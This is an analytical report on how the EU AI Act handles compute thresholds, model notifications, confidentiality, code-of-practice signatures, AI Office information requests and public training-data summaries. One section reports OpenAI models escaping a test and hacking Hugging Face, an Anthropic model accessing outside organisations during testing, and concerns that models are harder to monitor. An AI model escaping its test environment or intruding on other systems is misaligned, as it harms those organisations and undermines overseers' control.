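A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One of the guidelines' examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the second model is above the 10^23 line.

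Now take a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is four and a half times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but less than half of the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53. The model reaches the EU threshold after 3.3 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the way through its training, and would need more than 33 trillion to reach the American threshold.

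The hardware method should give about the same answer. If the developer used 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and ran them at 40 per cent of that speed, the training would take about 88 days. An official with the full form could therefore check the compute total against both the number of parameters and tokens and the training time in chip-days. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify several entries and keep them consistent.

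This check uses a formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them at a time. If the model in the example used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. The form asks for the total number of parameters, so an official would also need to know how many were active, and 20 words on the architecture may not include that number. The developer also supplies all the entries, and could submit false numbers that are consistent with each other.

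The compute figure is also less exact than its two significant figures suggest. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 4.5 × 10^25, the actual figure could therefore be anywhere between about 3.2 and 5.9 × 10^25. The filing of 2.4 × 10^25 in the earlier example would be within 2 per cent of the actual figure only if the developer had measured its compute precisely, which the guidelines don't require. If a treaty set its limit at 5 × 10^25, a developer could report 4.5 × 10^25 in good faith and be over the limit.

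National authorities see compute only as an order of magnitude, but the form gives them energy use to two significant figures, from which they can estimate compute. If each of the 15,000 chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 88-day run would use about 44,000 megawatt-hours. An official who knew the type of chip and its power draw, and guessed that the developer had kept the chips at between 30 and 50 per cent of peak speed, could work back to a total between 3.4 and 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a far narrower range than the tenfold one that an order of magnitude leaves. Anyone designing declarations for a treaty would have to check what others could infer by combining the entries.

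### Notifying the Commission of a large model

Developers send the form only when the AI Office asks for it, but they must report a very large model unprompted. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the developer knows that it will.

A developer will usually know before training starts whether a model will reach the compute threshold. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance. The guidelines tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute use, because later fine-tuning could take the model over it.

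Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model completes its estimate on 1 June and starts training on 3 June. Its notice is due by 15 June, 12 days into the run. The model's actual compute would pass 10^25 FLOP about a week later. So the Commission would learn of the run early, but possibly after it had started. The quarterly rule that the U.S. Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have given officials more warning, since it covered plans up to six months ahead.

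The notice also contains much less than the American reports would have. Under the guidelines, it should include in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. The guidelines don't mention the location of the data centre, the schedule or the security of the weights. Still, the figure may be for a run that has barely begun, when it is most useful to a rival.

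A developer can argue that its model should be exempt from the stricter duties despite its size. The developer must show that the model does not match the most advanced ones or, exceptionally, that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Safeguards do not count as a reason, since the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must let the developer see a draft decision and respond.

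A developer that contests the classification may have to describe an unfinished model in some detail, while one that accepts it can send just a compute figure and the method behind it. The developer contesting it should supply the benchmark scores that the model has achieved or is expected to achieve. The guidelines also strongly advise it to add anything else that bears on the model's abilities, such as the architecture, parameter count, number of training examples, data processing methods and training techniques. If developers contested the classification, that would be good evidence that they trusted the Commission with such facts, because they would be volunteering them to avoid a regulatory burden. A developer that accepted the stricter duties might be protecting its secrets, but it might equally have had a weak case.

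The Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk on its own initiative, including models that developers failed to report. It must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, though it may leave out trade secrets. That exception matters for models still in training, because an entry on the list could reveal a product before its developer announced it. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list.

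### How the Act protects the documents

The main protection is in Article 78. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, everyone involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, and in particular protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

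Under the *Transparency Chapter* of the code of practice, the AI Office states the legal basis and purpose of each request for information, and asks only for the items on the form that are strictly necessary at the time. National authorities have to request the information through the AI Office, and they typically need it because another company has built a high-risk product on the model. Developers keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

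Under these rules, most of the information usually stays in the developer's own files. An intruder in the AI Office's computers would find only what officials had requested and not yet deleted. The American trade associations had asked for safer storage, while the European arrangement reduces the amount the regulator stores. The disadvantage is that the regulator has no standing archive that would help it notice, for example, that a developer's latest figures are inconsistent with its earlier ones.

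The "strictly necessary" condition also limits requests less than its wording suggests, because the AI Office decides in the first instance what it needs, and the code commits developers to providing information beyond the form if the office needs it for its tasks. Article 78 gives developers a strong but not absolute promise of confidentiality. It does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and it allows the exceptions in the EU's law on trade secrets, which protect journalists and whistleblowers among others.

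### What the AI Office may ask for, and what it has received

Through its AI Office, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes to it or order its recall from the market. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine for ignoring the obligations as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

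The Commission could not use these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, but the duties applied a year earlier. Under the guidelines, developers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model for the European market were expected to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In the first year, developers therefore had a legal duty but faced no immediate penalty for neglecting it.

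That makes their conduct in the first year more informative than their conduct since. In March 2026, the regulatory news service MLex quoted an AI Office official as saying that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026). This is the best available sign that exposure to the regulator bothered the big companies, but it is only one official's impression. The official was also complaining about the data summary, which companies have to publish, and a company may be reluctant to publish something it would tell a regulator in confidence. Large companies may also have been waiting for their lawyers to settle what the rules required.

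Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests show what the office wanted to know, but the developers' replies are confidential. The office may therefore not have everything the Act allows it to see, and it is unclear how many completed forms it holds or how many compute notifications it has received.

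Signatories of an open letter in November 2026 argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories wanted tougher enforcement and had reason to stress its weaknesses, but the text of the Act supports them on this point, since the duty to notify begins with a developer's own estimate. The AI Office does have one independent source of information, a secure tool through which people who work with developers can report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The Future of Life Institute had requested a similar channel from the US government in 2024.

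### A foreign authority

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American developers must appoint a representative in the EU before they put a model on the market there, and they answer to the AI Office, which is part of a foreign government. In this respect, the European rules are a closer precedent for treaty inspection than the American survey of 2024, in which companies reported confidentially to their own government.

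A US company has some reason to be wary. Help Net Security describes relations between the large American developers and the Commission as already tense, partly because the Commission has been pushing for "tech sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign technology. That phrase is in the job title of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who speaks for the AI Office. A developer might fear that what it tells the regulator will help a European competitor. Article 78 forbids this, and fairly few people could do it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office employs over 140 people, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit.

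Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could in principle share an American developer's compute figure with a regulator in London or Tokyo. The article doesn't rule out sharing it with Beijing, but the EU would first have to be satisfied that the Chinese authorities would keep it secret.

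## Who signed the EU code, and what the AI Office has asked for since

The AI Act's duties are binding, but a developer can choose how to show that it meets them. The usual way to do so is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and a developer that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The code creates no binding duties of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, so a company that refuses to sign has the same duties as one that signs.

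Signing is therefore a freer choice than filing the documents the Act requires, and better evidence of what a developer can tolerate. But the Commission gives developers reasons to sign, offering signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a presumption that signatories who follow the code comply with the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission tells developers outside the code to compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It says they may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. So even a developer that wanted less contact with officials had some reason to sign.

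### Who signed, and what they said about it

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. It is unclear why the list shrank, but the large technology companies Kroet named were all still on it. Meta was not on the list, and neither were DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of the leading Chinese developers.

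Most of these signatures show little about how much exposure developers can tolerate. The safety and security chapter, which requires the most disclosure, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so a small company with no such model gives up nothing by signing it. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 developers to whom it applied. The informative signatures are from the few developers with very large models, and European Commission officials say that most of the relevant companies have signed.

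Google signed the code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the decision in a blog post on 30 July 2025 and warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. His concerns included departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and "requirements that expose trade secrets". He did not identify those requirements or say whether Google feared exposure to officials, customers or the public.

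xAI announced on its sister platform X that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It described the copyright chapter as overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back European companies that wanted to build on the most advanced models. He did not mention trade secrets in the post.

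### What signatories send to the AI Office

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer of a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a safety framework for the company, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

The framework describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk, including when it will test a model during development, how much risk it would accept, and which safeguards it would add as the risk grew. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, with its reasons. That estimate would be useful to a competitor because it is in effect a forecast of the company's progress. The chapter's opening principles (European Commission,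 2025) treat what signatories submit about future developments and business activities as subject to change, so the drafters evidently expected signatories to submit such information.

The model report is longer. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must provide it before they put the model on the market. It contains:

- a description of the model, including its architecture, its abilities, how the developer trained it and on what data, and its system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives it);
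- the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the risk analysis and evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards, including those that protect the weights from theft;
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none;
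- technical developments that could change the risks from AI more widely.

The last item comes closest to the methods that developers guard. It covers new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or ability, new findings about how models improve with scale, and techniques that make it easier to train a model across many sites. Signatories need only describe their architecture in about 20 words on the documentation form, but a signatory that had found an architecture much better than the usual transformer would have to summarise the new design's characteristics in the model report.

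A summary still reveals much less than the code. A developer could report that its new architecture processes long documents at a tenth of the usual cost, without explaining how to build it. A rival would learn that the improvement is possible, which is useful, but would still have to find the method. An official would learn that a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. The item on spreading training over many sites would also interest anyone enforcing a limit on training compute, since a run divided among small data centres is harder to detect.

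Incident reports have short deadlines. According to BCLP, a developer has two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The chapter allows ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report can be brief, but the developer must keep updating it until the matter is resolved and eventually explain the cause. Such reports seldom contain much that a competitor could use. The main dangers to the developer are embarrassment and lawsuits.

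### What a signatory may leave out

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the developer may withhold from the AI Office | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of adopting or changing it | Nothing | A summary, where necessary |
| Model report | By the day of release | Only what national security law requires it to withhold | A summary, where necessary |
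| Incident report | 2 to 15 days after learning of its model's involvement | What other EU law requires it to withhold | Nothing |
| Detailed records of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | No special exception | Nothing |

LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, also notes that signatories publish summaries only "as necessary", which the chapter explains as necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. It can't remove commercial information from the version it sends to the AI Office, but the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, protects that information.

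The national security exception depends on governments rather than firms. If American law forbade a developer to share the results of tests on nuclear weapons knowledge, the developer could remove them from its report. Otherwise, signatories have agreed not to redact information because it is a trade secret. This commitment goes further than the Act's documentation duties, because the AI Office receives the framework and model reports without asking but gets the documentation form only on request.

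The timing makes the commitment easier to tolerate. If a signatory releases a model on 1 October 2026, the full report is due that day. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later, on 22 October. By then customers will have been using the model for three weeks, and rivals will have begun to study it. Apart from the forecasts in the framework, officials learn little from the chapter about training runs that haven't started, which were the main subject of the American survey in 2024.

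It is also hard to know how fully signatories have kept their promises. Developers write their own reports, and much of the required description is "high-level", so an official with no other source might not notice that a developer had described an important technique in one vague sentence. In March 2026, more than seven months after most of the larger companies had signed, an AI Office official complained that they were hesitant to share information, though at least part of that complaint concerned the public summaries of training data.

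### Whether secrecy explains the refusals

xAI's partial refusal probably had little to do with fear of disclosure, since the company signed the chapter under which the AI Office learns the most. The copyright chapter mainly concerns conduct, such as obeying websites' instructions to programs that collect training data and giving copyright holders a way to complain. xAI more likely objected because these commitments could hurt it in a copyright dispute.

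xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter is harder to dismiss, because that chapter does involve disclosure. xAI gave no separate reason for it. Part of the documentation goes to companies that build on the model, and some of them may be competitors, so xAI may have worried more about those companies than about officials. But the Act requires xAI to document its models for both, whether or not it signs.

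Meta's case is more ambiguous because it refused the whole code. Its past conduct suggests that the documentation form was not the obstacle. In 2024 it released the weights of its Llama 3 models and reported in a long technical paper that the largest had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That public figure is as precise as the one the form reserves for the AI Office. However, Meta may have disliked disclosing some of the contents of the model reports. Kaplan's complaint about measures that went beyond the Act could have covered the forecasts, the outside evaluations or the summaries of new techniques.

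Refusing to sign would have been a poor way to hide such things, though, because Meta still has to assess its models' risks and document them for officials, and staying out invited more questions. By not signing, Meta kept the freedom to argue about how much the Act requires without having accepted the code's interpretation. That fits Kaplan's stated reason, legal uncertainty.

Google, by contrast, complained about trade secrets but signed. It could sincerely fear disclosure and still sign, because the Act would have exposed it to the regulator anyway. It had to weigh only the additional exposure under the code against fewer questions, greater legal certainty and some goodwill, and it evidently judged that the benefits were greater. Those benefits are worth less than access to the European market, so Google's signature puts a lower limit on the harm it expected from the additional exposure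 than compliance with the Act would on the harm it expected from the Act's requirements. This evidence covers only disclosure to the AI Office under Article 78.

### Powers to compel answers

The AI Office no longer had to rely on cooperation once its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request for information, as well as for unsafe conduct.

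The power to evaluate models is the closest thing in the Act to an inspection. The Commission may order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, or if the documents it has obtained are not enough to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that officials can seek access through an API, the interface that lets outside software send questions to a model, or to the source code. API access need not reveal much more than a paying customer could discover, unless the developer also removes the safeguards for the test. Developers guard few things more closely than their source code. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a developer might have to show its code to people from outside the AI Office.

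By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had used this power. If a large developer let officials read its source code and carried on its business as before, that would be better evidence about treaty inspection than any filing so far, and a lawsuit to prevent such access would be equally informative.

In its published guidance, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and says the AI Office has been holding them with developers, and receiving information, since 2025. The office is supposed to use its formal powers when these dialogues are not enough.

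### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Reports about these requests disagree on several points.

| | Date of the requests | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers | 24 August | Developers of general-purpose models | General duties, with extra questions for models with systemic risk |
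| Euractiv, from an interview with Virkkunen | The week of 26 August | Some developers of the most advanced models; separately, more than 30 companies | Security and safety for the first group; copyright for the second |
| AFP | Not given | More than 30 companies, unnamed | Mostly safety and copyright |
| Forkast, a news site | 29 August | More than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Safety and security; copyright and transparency |

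Mätzler's date is the most likely to be right, since the firm deals with the AI Office for its clients. The date also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which appeared on Wednesday 26 August and described the requests as that week's news. Forkast may have given the date the requests were announced instead of the date they were made. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Virkkunen discussed the matter on LinkedIn over a weekend, and 29 August was a Saturday.

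It is less clear who received the requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, which would suggest that the AI Office wrote to at least some companies that had not signed the code. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Forkast's list of names is therefore doubtful, since officials might have skipped OpenAI or Anthropic because they had been talking to them since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

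Virkkunen gave more detail about the questions. The Commission asked developers how they protected their models and buildings to stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release.

None of these questions requires a developer to reveal a recipe that a competitor could copy. The question about theft is the most sensitive, because a full answer describes the defences around the weights. If an intruder obtained several developers' answers from the AI Office's files, that could do more harm than a leak of all their compute figures. A developer can limit the danger by describing its policies in general terms and leaving out details such as its network layout, but then officials can't tell whether the defences work.

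Mätzler comments that what the AI Office titled a "simple request for information" was less simple than it sounded. Euractiv explains that if a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Some of the copyright questions went to developers that had ignored informal enquiries, so a few companies were evidently willing not to answer the AI Office when they faced no penalty for it.

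### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented requests followed two security failures in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

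Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, had complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post or if the Commission did not pass it on to Parliament.

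The talks did not satisfy the AI Office. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient.

According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. That question is more sensitive than the others, because an honest answer might describe how a company trains its newest models and how well its staff can follow those models' reasoning. Similarly, the model report should mention anything that makes a model's reasoning harder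 for people to follow.

Both companies replied. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that officials were assessing the answers. It also cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The answers are confidential, so a plan to investigate might mean that the companies withheld information, or that they answered fully and the facts looked bad.

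OpenAI and Anthropic also had an argument for refusing, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during internal testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act applied. The companies answered anyway, and neither appears to have gone to court over the request. They may have wanted to avoid a fine, or to avoid looking evasive about incidents that had already made headlines. Answering was also less harmful to them than it would have been for a secret failure, because they had already published the most damaging fact, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

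## Public summaries of training data in the EU

The documentation form and what OpenAI and Anthropic told the AI Office are confidential. But Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This includes developers of open-source models, most of whom are exempt from the confidential documentation.

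Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", which means that developers list their main data collections and describe their other sources in prose. The summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while taking account of developers' trade secrets. These aims conflict, because a photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her pictures needs details about its sources, and some of those details would help a rival build a similar dataset.

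A developer could hardly object to telling a treaty inspector what it has already published, but how much it has published depends on what the EU template requires developers to disclose.

### The template, part by part

The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the full form and the reasoning behind it.

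| Part | What the developer publishes | What a competitor still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three bands each for text, images, audio and video; languages; the latest date of collection | Exact amounts, or the share from each source |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links; a general description of the rest | How much the developer kept of each |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data | Who granted them, and for what content |
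| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones already publicly known; a general description of the others | The remaining names and suppliers |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages); dates; types of site; the top 10 per cent of domains | Which pages it used, and how much text from each |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | How much, and how it chose what to keep |
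| Synthetic data | Names of the marketed models that produced it; information about any others | The prompts, the amounts and the selection |
| Processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | How it filters for quality |

The size bands are much vaguer than the figure in the confidential form. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range. Suppose a competitor sees that a model is in the top band and has learned elsewhere that it is dense and has 500 billion parameters. If the developer trained on all the text at least once, the competitor can calculate that training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but can't calculate a maximum.

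A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a developer took 8 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it would have to name every dataset that supplied more than 240 billion. A competitor could download the named datasets but would not know whether a given one supplied 4 per cent or 90 per cent of the public text.

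The list of scraped domains would be the most useful part of the summary to a rival, which could send its own crawler to the same sites, though it would still have to work out which pages were worth keeping. Developers rank domains by how much content they took from each and list the top 10 per cent, so a large company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped 10,000 domains would list 500, and one that scraped 2 million would list 1,000.

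The ranking method is also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers might rank domains separately for each type of content or all together, and that the Commission had not settled how to measure size. Because video files are much larger than text files, a single ranking by file size could consist mostly of video sites and leave out the newspapers and forums that supplied the text.

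Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data. They tick a box to confirm that they have licences and mark the types of content covered. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. Developers name the main private datasets they obtained in other ways if their use is public knowledge, and otherwise describe them in general terms. Competitors therefore learn almost nothing from the summary about the data that is hardest to copy.

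In the template's synthetic data section, a developer must provide information about any unreleased models that generated its training data. This partly fills the gap that distillation leaves in the EU's compute figures, because an official could learn that an undeclared model exists, though the template does not require the developer to state the model's size.

The template is designed not to reveal the data mixture. The Commission states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, and the size bands apply to the total across all sources. The section on processing also leaves out data selection meant to make a model more capable. Suppose one developer trains on 12 trillion tokens, of which 70 per cent is web text, 20 per cent code and 10 per cent synthetic data. Another trains on 40 trillion, of which 30 per cent is web text, 30 per cent code and 40 per cent synthetic data.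 If both got their material from the same places, their summaries could be identical.

### When a summary is due

Developers must publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market. For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act gives them until 2 August 2027.

Developers of models released before August 2025 may leave gaps in their summaries if they no longer have the information or if retrieving it would be disproportionately hard, but they must disclose the gaps and give reasons. A developer that modifies an existing model can limit the new summary to the data it used for the modification. If the original model was released before August 2025, most of the training data may go undescribed until August 2027.

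A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether a particular book or song was in the training data, so the summary's contents are mostly unverified.

### From four summaries to eighty

In the first months, the largest developers ignored the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of training data in the documents released with these models and with new Mistral models. Open Future is a think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the template and wanted more disclosure, but an academic audit soon reached the same conclusion.

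For their audit, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched websites, model pages and technical reports in January 2026. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and four from other developers. They also found a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as following it. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

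The auditors broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had named its crawlers. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to those they considered important. They averaged the results into a transparency score, which measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which measured whether people could find and understand it. One auditor scored each summary and another reviewed the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than agreement between two independent scorers would be.

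The leading developers began to publish when enforcement was imminent. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has the date 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later. By 7 August the same research group had found 39 summaries and considered 20 missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December, with 46 missing. It had graded 64 of the 80, including these:

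| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
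| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |

All six developers that had published nothing in January had published at least one summary by December. They included Meta, which refused the whole code of practice, and xAI, which refused the transparency chapter. By August the auditors had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December they had also found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese companies and companies that had refused all or part of the code were therefore willing to publish at least a thin account of their data to stay in the European market.

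The timing suggests that the threat of a fine mattered more than the duty to publish. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, so developers had little pressure to publish sooner. Late or missing summaries don't show that every developer was protecting secrets. IBM scored highest in the 2025 transparency index, yet the tracker lists four IBM models without a required summary and none with one. IBM had already shown that it was comfortable with public disclosure, so it may have given the form a low priority.

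The auditors may also have overcounted the missing summaries. They call their list preliminary, and the Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the content would be identical. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the auditors acknowledge that OpenAI might not need a second one if Sol is only a variant of Luna.

### A closed model and an open one

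OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a closed developer can fill in most of the form and reveal little. OpenAI finished the summary on 2 September 2026, a day before the model went on the market. It selected the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. It reported using public datasets of all four types but named only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which it listed only as a source of text.

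That list is hard to believe under the 3 per cent rule. If no public image dataset supplied more than 3 per cent of the public images, OpenAI must have used at least 34 such datasets, because 33 could supply at most 99 per cent. The same applies separately to audio and to video. OpenAI may have drawn on that many small collections, but it more likely left out some large ones.

OpenAI also avoided two direct questions. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, it added a box marked "other" instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. It listed types of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, instead of domains. It named its crawler, GPTBot, and gave a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so it can't have been crawling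 the web itself when the earliest material was collected.

The summary contains some facts that a competitor might want. OpenAI said it generated synthetic data with models including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with internal and third-party models that it did not name. It also hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work. The most recent training data dated from no later than 6 August, four weeks before release, which gives a rival some idea of how quickly OpenAI can turn new data into a product. None of this would let a rival reproduce the dataset, and a rival could have guessed some of it.

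Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme led by public universities. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, its training data summary covers four models, follows the template closely and has an entry in every field, including those that do not apply. It received full marks for its account of public datasets. The auditors marked some checks on scraping as not applicable, which suggests that the developers relied on data that others had collected. The summary's main fault was that it included irrelevant information.

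A competitor would learn more about data sources from the Apertus summary than from OpenAI's. But a public research programme loses little if others copy its data, and one that uses public datasets has fewer secrets. The Apertus summary shows that the template is workable, but not that a company selling a leading model could be equally open without harm.

Developers that are open about a model are not always open about its data. Microsoft released Phi-4's weights, but the auditors gave the model's data document the lowest scores of the five they examined, 33 per cent for transparency and 25 per cent for usefulness. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

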